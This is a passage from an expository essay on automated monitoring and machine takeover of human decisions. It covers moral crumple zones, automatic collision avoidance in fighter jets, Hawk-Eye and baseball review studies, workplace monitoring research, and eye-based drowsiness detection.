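Yeung was writing mainly about search engines and social media, whose owners profit from steering people. A hospital may have no such motive, and a dosage rule that treats all doctors alike is more like a speed hump, which slows every driver. Her argument applies to monitors that adapt their prompts to the individual, and it is most serious when designers tune those prompts to increase agreement. It hardly applies to an alert that is the same for everyone and states its reason.

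### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that after an accident in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for events over which they had limited control, and that this protects the technology. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automated system had data on the water level in the steam generator, but the control room had no direct indicator of it, so the operators inferred it from readings linked to another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks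 a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse. But they had acted on misleading information in a control room that other people had designed, and the managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The argument, applied to monitoring, is that an AI monitor can take over much of the actual control of decisions while the user formally remains the decision maker. People assign responsibility by formal role, so the user is held responsible for decisions that are no longer fully theirs.

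Suppose the 86-year-old takes the new drug, faints and breaks her hip. The record shows that the doctor ordered the drug. It doesn't show the original plan or any disagreement, because the software logs a disagreement only when a doctor goes ahead despite a warning, and this doctor gave in. If the doctor had kept to the original plan and the patient had had a stroke, the record would have shown that the doctor ignored a warning. Either way, the record makes the doctor look responsible, and the target that took no account of falls gets little attention.

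Defenders can reply that the doctor was in control, with the relevant knowledge, enough time and the authority to refuse, so it is hard to call the blame misplaced. Fear of review may be a partial excuse, but most people would expect a doctor to put up with some discomfort for a patient's sake. This reply is good in the doctor's case, but it is weaker for a pilot with five seconds to judge an alarm, and it fails when the review is binding. Experiments on liability can test whether jurors blame people more for overruling a machine.

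Records can also protect the user. If the log kept the doctor's first plan and reasons, the exact alert and the rule behind it, an investigator could see how the decision had changed. Clear rules about who is responsible for what may also help before the decision is made. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that people can feel less answerable when they can say "the model suggested it", and that explicit expectations about review can remind them of their responsibility before they decide. Elish's argument therefore counts against arrangements in which the people held responsible are not the ones in control, and monitoring does not have to create such an arrangement.

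### Remedies that conflict

None of the four arguments rules out all monitoring. An alert could apply the same rule to every doctor, give a reason the doctor can check, appear only on the doctor's screen and leave no record. The doctor treating the 86-year-old could read it, consider her falls and keep the original plan. They would not have to satisfy a reviewer or resist a prompt tailored to them, and would change the plan only if the alert's reason convinced them. They could still be misled, as many radiologists in Dratsch's study were by false suggestions, but that risk applies to advice in general.

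Pettit's argument comes closest to a general objection, because it applies even to a well-designed monitor run by well-meaning managers. The hospital could still switch on logging next month. To meet the objection, the doctors would need a rule against logging that they could enforce, and a better alert would not replace it.

Most hospitals will want some record, however. A full log helps investigators assign blame fairly and gives doctors evidence for an appeal, but it also gives reviewers more to question, which increases the pressure on doctors to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The hospital can ease that pressure by limiting who may open the log and for what purpose, but a cautious doctor will be reassured only if the limit holds after a patient is harmed.

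## The case that the human should not always have the last word

The third view is that the machine should act without asking when the person can't, or may not be able to, respond in time. A fighter pilot who has fainted in a hard turn can't use an alert, and a driver who is looking at the radio when the car ahead brakes may not be able to use one in time. Billings, who wanted monitoring to inform the person in command, and critics of monitoring, who want to protect that person's judgement, both assume that the person is able to decide.

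Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Sheridan, who devised the ten-level scale of automation, defend "machine-initiated trading of authority" in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012). Under this arrangement, control passes temporarily from the person to the machine when the machine detects a need for it. They accept that this breaks the rule that the human must be in command, but argue that safety sometimes requires it. Inagaki (2011) had already argued, in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, that an assistance system's ability to cope with a driver's mistake depends on how much authority it has.

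Inagaki and Sheridan think that if the computer always knew the right action, it would be almost obvious that it should have the last word, since people ignore some warnings and need time to act on the rest. They therefore model a computer that makes mistakes.

### When the driver fails to act

In the first case, the car ahead brakes hard. The computer judges whether the traffic is dangerous and, if so, checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects danger and no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. Both judgements can be wrong, which gives three situations to compare:

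| True situation | Why the computer steps in | Effect of a warning | Effect of automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, driver not braking | It judges both correctly | Prevents a crash if the driver responds | Prevents a crash |
| Danger, driver already braking | It misses the driver's braking | May confuse or annoy the driver | The car may brake a little harder than the driver expected |
| No danger, driver not braking | It mistakes safe traffic for dangerous traffic | False alarm, which can cost the driver's trust | Needless braking, with a risk of being hit from behind |

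When a driver fails to brake for a danger, automatic braking prevents the crash if the system detects both the danger and the failure to brake. A warning also requires the driver to respond. Suppose the system has a 95% chance of detecting the danger and a 98% chance of detecting the failure to brake, and the driver has an 80% chance of responding to a warning (invented figures). Multiplying these chances shows that automatic braking would prevent 93% of the crashes and a warning 74%. Automatic braking can't do worse than a warning in this situation, because it needs the same detections but not the driver's response.

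The second situation should be rare, since a car can easily detect a pressed brake pedal. The third is the main argument against takeover, because needless braking happens as often as a needless warning would but does more harm.

The computer can reduce these errors by collecting more evidence before it acts. Automatic braking can wait longer than a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver too little time to react. A machine that is allowed to brake can therefore be more certain before it intervenes than one that may only warn. But the model assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently and that the brakes work when it applies them, and a single software fault could violate both assumptions.

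### When the driver does the wrong thing

In the second case, a driver is about to change lanes while a faster vehicle approaches from behind. The computer now works in the opposite order, first inferring that the driver means to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checking whether the move is safe. It can respond with a warning, with "soft protection" that stiffens the steering wheel but still lets the driver turn it, or with "hard protection" that temporarily ignores the driver's steering.

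Hard protection prevents the most collisions when the lane change is dangerous. All three responses are equally likely to be wrong when the computer misjudges a safe lane change. In that case, a warning is only annoying and a stiff wheel takes some extra force to turn, but hard protection stops the driver from changing lanes.

The computer can also misjudge the driver's intention, which is harder to detect than a pressed pedal. A driver who wasn't going to turn would hear a needless warning but wouldn't notice steering protection that came without an alert. (Whether a machine should act without telling the driver is a separate question.) Drivers also differ in how large a gap they consider safe, so Inagaki and Sheridan think no single threshold can satisfy them all.

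Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic intervention in a driving simulator in 2007 and 2008. Warnings prevented fewer accidents because some drivers disregarded them. Drivers accepted automatic braking well, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it was safer than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer made no errors, so the drivers can't have been reacting to bad interventions in the simulator.

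### A threshold for taking over

Inagaki and Sheridan compare the chances of different errors but do not assign costs to them. Adding costs gives a simple rule for when a machine should act. Let p be the probability that an action is needed, B the harm that a needed action averts, and C the cost of a needless one. If the machine acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because it pays C only when the action was needless. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pB. Acting is better when

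pB > (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B).

This has the same form as the threshold for the doctor deciding on a second blood pressure drug.

Suppose a car's monitor detects signs that the driver may be falling asleep, and the car can pull over by itself. For illustration, let the harm of the crash it might avert be 100 and the harm of a needless stop be 25. Pulling over then has a lower expected harm than doing nothing if the probability that the driver needs the takeover is above 25/125, or 20%. At 30%, doing nothing has an expected harm of 30 and pulling over 17.5. At 10%, the figures are 10 and 22.5. The car should therefore sometimes pull over even though the driver is probably fine. Whether a real drowsiness warning clears the threshold depends on how common drowsiness is and how accurate the sensor is.

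Comparing takeover with doing nothing makes takeover look better than it should, because the car could sound an alarm instead. Suppose an alarm costs nothing and rouses a drowsy driver in time with probability r. Takeover then averts only the harm that the alarm would have failed to prevent, so the threshold becomes

C / (C + (1 − r)B).

If r is 80%, the threshold rises from 20% to about 56%. If the driver can't respond at all, r is zero and the threshold falls back to 20%. Whether takeover is justified therefore depends on both the size of the danger and whether the person could still deal with it after a warning.

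The rule doesn't determine what C should be. A driver who objects to losing control of the car, and not just to the delay, would set C above 25. If C were 100, the original threshold would be 50%.

### Automatic collision avoidance

The US Air Force already lets a machine take control from a pilot. In May 2016, a trainee flying an F-16 fighter fainted during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes the aircraft falling from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while the trainee's instructor called "recover" over the radio. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed. By the time the trainee woke, saw the ground coming and began to pull up, as he told Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the aircraft had already started its own recovery.

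The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As a crash becomes likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not, the system takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the aircraft is clear. It then returns control to the pilot.

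The designers of the ground collision avoidance system for fighter jets gave it three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that pilots turn off systems that constantly interfere, after which the systems provide no benefit. A needless takeover can therefore leave pilots with less protection later. The threshold rule omits this later loss because it considers one decision at a time. It would seem to favour acting even when a crash is unlikely, since a pilot's life is worth far more than a spoiled training manoeuvre. A fighter can also pull up very sharply, which lets the system wait until a crash is almost certain.

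Designers originally planned to let pilots override the recovery at any time, because pilots were adamant about having final authority. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, they changed their minds after flight tests showed that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude. The system now locks out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery, though the pilot can pull up harder. The pilot can still cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, but is much less likely to overrule the system by accident.

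The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in the F-22 fighter, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, an alert sounded and the pilot recovered the aircraft without the system taking over.

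Even so, this is strong evidence that takeover can save lives. An unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have died, so the benefit is much clearer than in a comparison of accident rates before and after a new device. The count leaves out any needless recoveries, though. Pilots resisted the system at first, partly because they didn't want to give up control. The first life it saved changed many minds, according to the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for American public servants. The US Navy is now adopting it too, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

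The system is evidence for letting automation take over from people who are too slow or too impaired to act, but it is much weaker evidence for overruling people because they are often wrong. A hospital that blocks a doctor's order usually has time to ask the doctor to explain it, and doctors disagree about treatments far more than pilots disagree about whether to avoid a crash.

### Hard and soft limits

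Some aircraft restrict pilots at all times, not only in emergencies. These restrictions help keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which it can fly safely. A hard limit prevents the pilot from leaving the envelope, while a soft limit only makes leaving it harder.

Billings compares two fighters. The F-16's flight controls have hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 lets the pilot exceed its limits but handles progressively worse as the pilot does so. The chief test pilot of the MiG-29's maker argued that this design lets pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative. The MD-11 airliner also lets pilots override its protections, by applying extra force to the controls.

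Hard limits protect pilots who are making a mistake, but also stop those with a good reason to exceed the limit, such as avoiding a collision. Pilots in either situation can override a soft limit. The choice between them therefore depends on how often people who exceed a limit are right to do so. Billings noted that evidence for either approach is hard to obtain because such emergencies are so rare. He also warned that hard limits put designers in "ultimate command", although the pilot remains responsible for the flight.

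Protection of either kind might also make pilots less careful. Billings asked whether pilots who believe that the aircraft will prevent their errors will pay less attention to its limits. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a more general warning that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. But pilots use autopilots routinely, whereas a system like Auto GCAS acts so rarely that pilots lose almost no practice because of it.

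### Objections to takeover

A machine can be badly wrong in a situation its designers didn't foresee. If the ground proximity system had been able to take control from Sullenberger over the Hudson, it might have commanded a climb when the aircraft had almost no thrust. Defenders of takeover systems can reply that such a system should have a narrow purpose and a cancel switch, but the switch helps only if the pilot has time to use it, and Sullenberger's crew had little time.

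People also respond badly to emergencies that designers did foresee. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, reports that pilots often don't respond to an airliner's collision-avoidance system exactly as intended, which reduces its safety benefits. The Airbus A380's autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre itself. *Automatic airborne collision avoidance systems*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, notes that this keeps pilots from overreacting or doing the opposite of what the system advised, and that they may still choose to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

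Sensors and software can also fail. The device on the Swift Aire flight shut down a healthy engine because of a broken hose. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* attributes the April 2026 crash of a prototype military drone to the drone's newly designed autopilot. Auto GCAS is designed to switch itself off if it can't verify its sensor readings, but such checks can miss faults.

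In the FAA-sponsored report *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) accept that any automatic ground collision avoidance system has some chance of causing harm. They propose weighing that chance against the deaths from crashes into terrain, and require a way for pilots of light aircraft to disconnect the system. Weighing the two is a reasonable way to judge the total risk, but the risks and benefits may fall on different people. A careful pilot who is unlikely to hit a mountain gains little from the system but still bears the risk that it will fail.

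Takeover can also leave someone responsible for an action they didn't choose, which is the problem Elish described. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is responsible when an autonomous system directly causes a harm that nobody foresaw. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a person who keeps full authority but has almost no time to use it doesn't have much control either, and that it may be unwise to blame them for the result.

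Defenders have two further replies. The first is that takeover can be limited to a few seconds, as in Auto GCAS, so that the pilot remains in command for the rest of the flight. This would not justify an emergency landing system that keeps control until the aircraft is on the ground. That system has to rely on the second reply, that the pilot is incapacitated, which depends on the system detecting incapacity correctly or on someone aboard pressing a button.

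The other reply is that people can delegate authority in advance. In the F-22, the pilot sets the minimum altitude that triggers an automatic recovery, according to Popular Science. A takeover at that altitude follows from the pilot's own decision, even if the pilot is unconscious by then. This is a good answer for pilots who understand the system and are free to decline it, but a weaker one when an employer installs the system and orders people to use it. Some pilots would also want control during the flight. *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy*, from the pilots' association ALPA Japan, holds that in normal operation pilots should have "full and sole authority" over the level of automation and be able to undo automatic changes immediately.

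### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of the three views can agree about an unconscious pilot and still disagree about a doctor or a tired driver. Evidence can help answer the first five of these questions, but the last two are mainly about values.

1. Do people decide better or worse when a machine checks them? The case for monitoring needs them to correct more errors than the monitoring causes. Critics expect people to choose whatever is easiest to defend.
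2. How accurately can a machine estimate a person's condition and goals? Errors produce bad alerts, but they do more harm when the machine can take over.
3. When does an interruption help? An alert can prevent an error or distract someone at a critical moment. If it would come too late to use, the case for takeover is stronger.
4. What does the person need to know about the monitor? Advance delegation requires people to know when the machine will act, but people who know a monitor's rule can also learn to satisfy it.
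5. Do people overrule the machine when it is wrong, and follow it when it is right? If they do, alerts and soft limits may be enough. If they don't, a formal right to overrule protects neither safety nor independent judgement.
6. Who must agree to the monitoring, and who may see the record? A defender of advisory alerts can do without a record. For critics such as Pettit, control over the record may matter more than the alerts themselves.
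7. Is it worth accepting some additional harm to let people decide for themselves? Someone who values the last word only because it leads to good results should give it up when a machine does better. Someone who also values it for its own sake will set a higher threshold for takeover, particularly when the person deciding bears most of the risk.

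## How people decide differently when a machine checks them

Professional sport offers some of the best evidence on whether people decide better or worse when a machine checks them. In tennis and baseball, cameras recorded where the ball went both before and after players were allowed to appeal to a machine, so researchers can count the officials' mistakes in both periods. Mistakes are much harder to count in medicine, where doctors often disagree about what the right decision was.

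### A moved threshold or a better eye

An official can make fewer mistakes of one kind without getting better at the job. Suppose a tennis official judges 200 balls that land close to the line, 100 of them in and 100 out. Of the balls that are out, 50 look clearly out to the official, 30 probably out, 15 probably in and 5 clearly in. Of the balls that are in, 50 look clearly in, 30 probably in, 15 probably out and 5 clearly out. The official still has to choose a decision threshold, which is how clearly a ball must look in before they call it in.

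| How the official decides | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a ball in only if it looks clearly in | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Calls a ball in if it looks clearly or probably in | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Calls a ball in unless it looks clearly out | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The official sees equally well in every row, but with each step down the table there are fewer mistaken "out" calls and more mistaken "in" calls. Better eyesight can reduce both kinds of mistake. If only 15 balls of each kind, rather than 20, looked as if they landed on the wrong side, an official using the middle rule would make 15 mistakes of each kind.

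The total doesn't show which of these has happened. An official who moved from the top row to the middle one would make 15 fewer mistakes without seeing any better, because the old threshold was too strict.

### Line calls in tennis

Professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls in March 2006. Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras, reconstructs the ball's path with a reported average error of 3.6 mm. Officials make their calls without seeing its output. If a player challenges a call, a stadium screen shows the crowd where the ball landed, and Hawk-Eye's result replaces the call if the official was wrong. The review is binding, but it covers only the calls that players challenge. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when the challenge fails.

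Hawk-Eye recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) combines these positions with records of challenges to reconstruct the officials' original calls. It covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 from before Hawk-Eye review and 589 from after it.

Before review was introduced, officials mistakenly called about 25% of balls "in" when they had landed out by less than 20 mm. Afterwards, that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed in by less than 20 mm fell by 4.1 points. Officials had become more likely to call close balls in, which suggests that they had moved their threshold for calling a ball out.

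Neither figure is conclusive alone. In a test that allows for the small number of tournaments, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if review had no effect) is 0.052 for the rise and 0.256 for the fall. There is stronger evidence that the changes differed between the two sides of the line. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change over the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, with a p-value of 0.034.

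Within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate fell by 1.1 points, but this was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a fall of nearly 3 points to a rise of about half a point. So there is no sign that officials generally became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes, as Billings worried pilots would. The exception was serves within 20 mm of the line, where the error rate rose by 7.3 points. Serves averaged 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h for other shots, and trying harder may not help much at that speed.

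Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, cite a 2024 version of the tennis study as finding that review reduced overall errors on close calls. The November 2026 version supports the shift towards "in" calls but not a clear gain in accuracy.

### Why "in" became the safer call

When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over because the ball was out. Overturning an "out" call causes more trouble because the call has already stopped play. The chair umpire must judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and then award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that decision too, so a mistaken "out" call can lead to an argument for the officials as well as a public correction.

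Officials who only wanted fewer reversals would probably have shifted toward calling close balls "out", because challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line, but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. The officials shifted toward "in" instead. They seem to have been avoiding the reversal of an "out" call, which was less likely but more unpleasant. The doctor who ordered a second blood pressure drug to avoid a logged disagreement made a similar choice.

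The officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After a reversal, their close calls shifted away from the mistake Hawk-Eye had just corrected. The shift was 8.9 points larger per reversal when the mistake was an "out" call. This evidence is only suggestive, because players choose which calls to challenge. The officials may also have learned from the screen that they had been calling too many close balls out, and Almog and colleagues can't separate an effort to correct that bias from a wish to avoid disputes.

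Tournaments also weren't assigned to use review at random. Nearly all the matches without review came earlier, and they came more often from top-tier tournaments. If officials had been drifting towards "in" for an unrelated reason, that could have produced similar results. The researchers found similar ball speeds and landing positions in both periods, and a leading official told them that training, staffing and instructions had not changed substantially. When they compared only tournaments they observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point contrast shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant, though this left only 17 of the 35 tournaments. The shift is probably real, but its size and cause are uncertain.

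### What the new mix of mistakes is worth

A monitor's value depends on the mistakes it corrects and on how people change their decisions because of it. The raw tennis figures, for every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, show how much the second part can matter:

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original mistakes before review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| Original mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
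| Mistakes that challenges corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 4.10 | 4.92 |

About 9.0 mistakes remained, compared with the 10.2 one would have predicted by assuming that officials would keep calling as they had before and that players would correct the same share of each kind of mistake. If every mistake is equally harmful and corrections have no drawbacks, the benefit of review is about 32% larger than that prediction implies.

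Compared with the prediction, the officials' new behaviour left 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls per 100. That is fewer mistakes overall, but the change in behaviour still makes review less valuable than predicted if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times (1.57 ÷ 0.39) the harm of a mistaken "out" call. A ratio that high seems unlikely in tennis. It is easy to imagine in medicine, where missing a cancer can do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan.

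### Balls and strikes in baseball

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call, and the Automated Ball-Strike system makes the final ruling.

Lee and colleagues counted 8,447 challenges between the start of the season and 24 August, and the system overturned 53.6% of the contested calls. Players mostly challenge calls they believe are wrong, so this figure is not the umpires' error rate. Players also miss or let pass many wrong calls. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it roughly 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%.

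To separate the umpires' threshold from the sharpness of their judgement, the researchers fitted a curve to the calls near each edge of the zone. In its basic form, the probability of a strike call is

1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ)).

Here d is how far inside a fixed reference edge the pitch passed, in inches. The threshold α is the distance outside that edge at which the umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike. The term σ measures how gradually the calls change around that point, so an umpire with a large σ often calls nearly identical pitches differently.

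The researchers extended the 2015–2025 trends by one year and compared them with the 2026 season. The umpires' boundary moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than the trend predicted. It moved most at the bottom of the zone and at the edge farthest from the batter. The sharpness of their calls stayed close to its trend, so the main change in 2026 was in where they drew the boundary.

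Umpires still made fewer mistakes on four-seam fastballs near an edge of the zone, where their overall error rate fell from an average of 27.1% in 2015–2025 to 19.9% in 2026. The share of pitches outside the zone that they wrongly called strikes fell from 41.9% to 25.0%, while the share of pitches inside the zone that they wrongly called balls barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%. Much of the improvement probably came from moving a badly placed threshold, as with the tennis official who moves from the top row to the middle one. The move also raised the share of changeups (a slower kind of pitch) inside the zone that umpires wrongly called balls, from 13.3% to 18.1%.

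Before 2026, umpires appeared to favour stars. They tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections than for other batters, and a larger one for star pitchers than for other pitchers. Both gaps then shrank, though the evidence is clearer for batters. But umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when the batter had two strikes and no balls.

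Umpires may have changed their calls because players could challenge them, because the league also redefined the strike zone in 2026, or both. The traditional zone was a three-dimensional space whose top and bottom depended on the batter's stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.

The league also began reporting where pitches crossed the middle of the plate instead of the front. Lee and colleagues recalculated the older pitches to match, measured all twelve seasons against one fixed zone, and adjusted for differences between that zone and each season's official one. These steps make the seasons comparable, but they can't isolate the effect review would have had without the new zone, because both changes reached every umpire at the same time.

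The umpires' responses to individual reversals are less exposed to this problem, because the definition stayed the same throughout the season. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary at that edge of the strike zone moved outwards for the rest of the game, compared with games in which a similar call was challenged and upheld. The other three edges did not clearly move. After the system changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but the evidence was weaker.

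The researchers detected neither shift at the start of the umpire's next game, although they could have missed a small one. Umpires also did not consistently get better at telling balls from strikes after a reversal. The corrections seem only to have made them wary of repeating a particular mistake that day.

### Monitoring in ordinary jobs

Employers often use electronic performance monitoring, which records and analyses work using tools such as call recording, location tracking or software that counts keystrokes. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples and found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting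 an employer's resources (0.09). A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation between people.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary analysis of 73 samples, found that monitoring had a stronger link with stress (0.19) and a small positive link with performance on assigned tasks (0.11). The performance figure is weak evidence that monitoring makes people work better, because it comes from a draft that preceded the journal article, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), and it conflicts with the near-zero estimate from Siegel's team.

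The design of the monitoring seems to matter more than its presence. In the preliminary analysis, workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and when workers had some control over how and when it happened (0.24 for each). More invasive monitoring went with worse performance (−0.22). Monitoring showed no performance benefit when employers gave no reason for it. Stress was higher for every stated purpose except training and development, for which no study had measured it.

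Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a stronger negative correlation with job satisfaction when it came with performance targets (−0.25, against −0.08 without). Monitoring's correlation with stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. Advisory monitors may therefore add to stress, because an alert is a form of feedback. The researchers also found a link between monitoring and stress in real workplaces (0.16) but not in laboratories (0.00), so short experiments may miss the strain of working under a monitor every day.

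Monitoring can change people's decisions even when its average effect on performance is near zero. In tennis, the overall change was about one point, but there were larger changes in opposite directions close to the line. Most workplace studies measured things like speed or rated performance, which wouldn't show whether people had traded one kind of mistake for another.

### When the judge is an AI

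The tennis study can't show whether officials reacted to review by a machine or to review in general. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), which shares two researchers with the tennis study, compared human and AI judges directly. The researchers paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures. They told about half that a graduate student would judge the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. Both groups knew that the judge wanted captions to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that each caption in the top 30% for its picture would earn a dollar.

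The workers with an AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, against 94). Among captions of the same length, theirs scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower, whether people or an AI graded them. These workers may have expected ChatGPT to reward length, which would fit the critics' argument that people adapt their work to whoever judges it. They were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, judging by how often they pasted text. Using these tools doesn't explain the lower quality, since captions written with outside help tended to be better. The experiment took place in November 2024, and people's ideas about what an AI judge rewards may have changed since.

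In Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, 382 people worked in a simulated workplace in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer. The researchers attribute this to workers reacting less emotionally when an AI evaluates them.

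If that holds for professionals, a machine reviewer may cause less of the fear that critics of monitoring describe. However, a harsh or faulty monitor may also go unchallenged more easily, because complaints are one way an organisation learns that its reviews are unfair. Both experiments compare an AI judge with a human one, so they can't show whether people do better with an AI judge than with no judge.

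### From binding review to advice

An advisory monitor should put less pressure on its user than Hawk-Eye review put on tennis officials, because its alerts don't reverse the user's decisions. Before 2006, when players gained the right to challenge calls, television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye replays to expose bad ones. Review added immediate public reversal, which may have mattered most to the officials.

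Any remaining pressure, such as from a log of rejected alerts, might affect some decisions more than others. If a hospital's alerts are mostly triggered by drugs that doctors order, and rarely by drugs they leave out, doctors who want to avoid alerts would have a reason to prescribe less. This is a prediction from the tennis results and has not been tested in either sport.

Accuracy is another difference. Hawk-Eye is almost always right, and Almog and colleagues caution that people may respond differently to a less reliable reviewer, because they can reasonably dispute its corrections. The officials also saw nothing from the machine until they had made their call. An alert often arrives while the user can still change their mind, so what it says can affect the decision, as well as the expectation of receiving it. The sports studies provide evidence about that expectation and about the after-effects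 of a correction, but not about advice that arrives during a decision. (Whether clinicians learn from alerts is a separate question.)

A hospital could measure how expecting an alert affects doctors' decisions by running its monitor silently for several months, then turning on the alerts and comparing the decisions doctors made before seeing any alert in each period. The tennis study allowed a similar comparison because Hawk-Eye recorded balls for a time without changing any calls. Reviewers who didn't know which period a case came from would need to count both the treatments that doctors wrongly gave and those they wrongly withheld. The number of flags would not be enough, since it could fall if doctors made better decisions or if they learned which orders the monitor doesn't flag.

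## Inferring fatigue, attention and workload, and reassigning tasks

State inference estimates a person's fatigue, attention or workload from signs such as drooping eyelids, a wandering gaze or a change in heartbeat. It is much less exact than Hawk-Eye, which can measure where a ball landed to within a few millimetres, but designers can still use it to decide when a machine should take over part of a person's task.

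### From a signal to a judgement

To detect drowsiness from the eyes, Ajayi, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, used software that locates six points around the eye in each video frame. From these it calculates the eye aspect ratio, which is roughly the height of the eye opening divided by its width:

(h₁ + h₂) / 2w

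Here h₁ and h₂ are the distances between the eyelids at two places, and w is the distance between the corners of the eye. An eye that is 30 pixels wide and open by 9 pixels has a ratio of 0.3, and the ratio falls as the eye closes.

A blink and the start of sleep can look the same in a single frame. The researchers therefore also measured the average ratio over recent frames, the change since the last frame, and whether the eye counted as closed. They trained statistical models to label sequences of 10, 20 or 30 frames as alert or drowsy. Using sequences instead of single frames helped more than adding the extra measurements.

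Simpler systems compare the eye aspect ratio with a fixed threshold. Ajayi and colleagues describe an Android app that sounds an alert when the ratio drops below 0.25. It could sound false alerts for a driver whose eyes are naturally narrow. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) reports that calibrating the eye and mouth thresholds to each driver before the drive improved accuracy by 2–3%.

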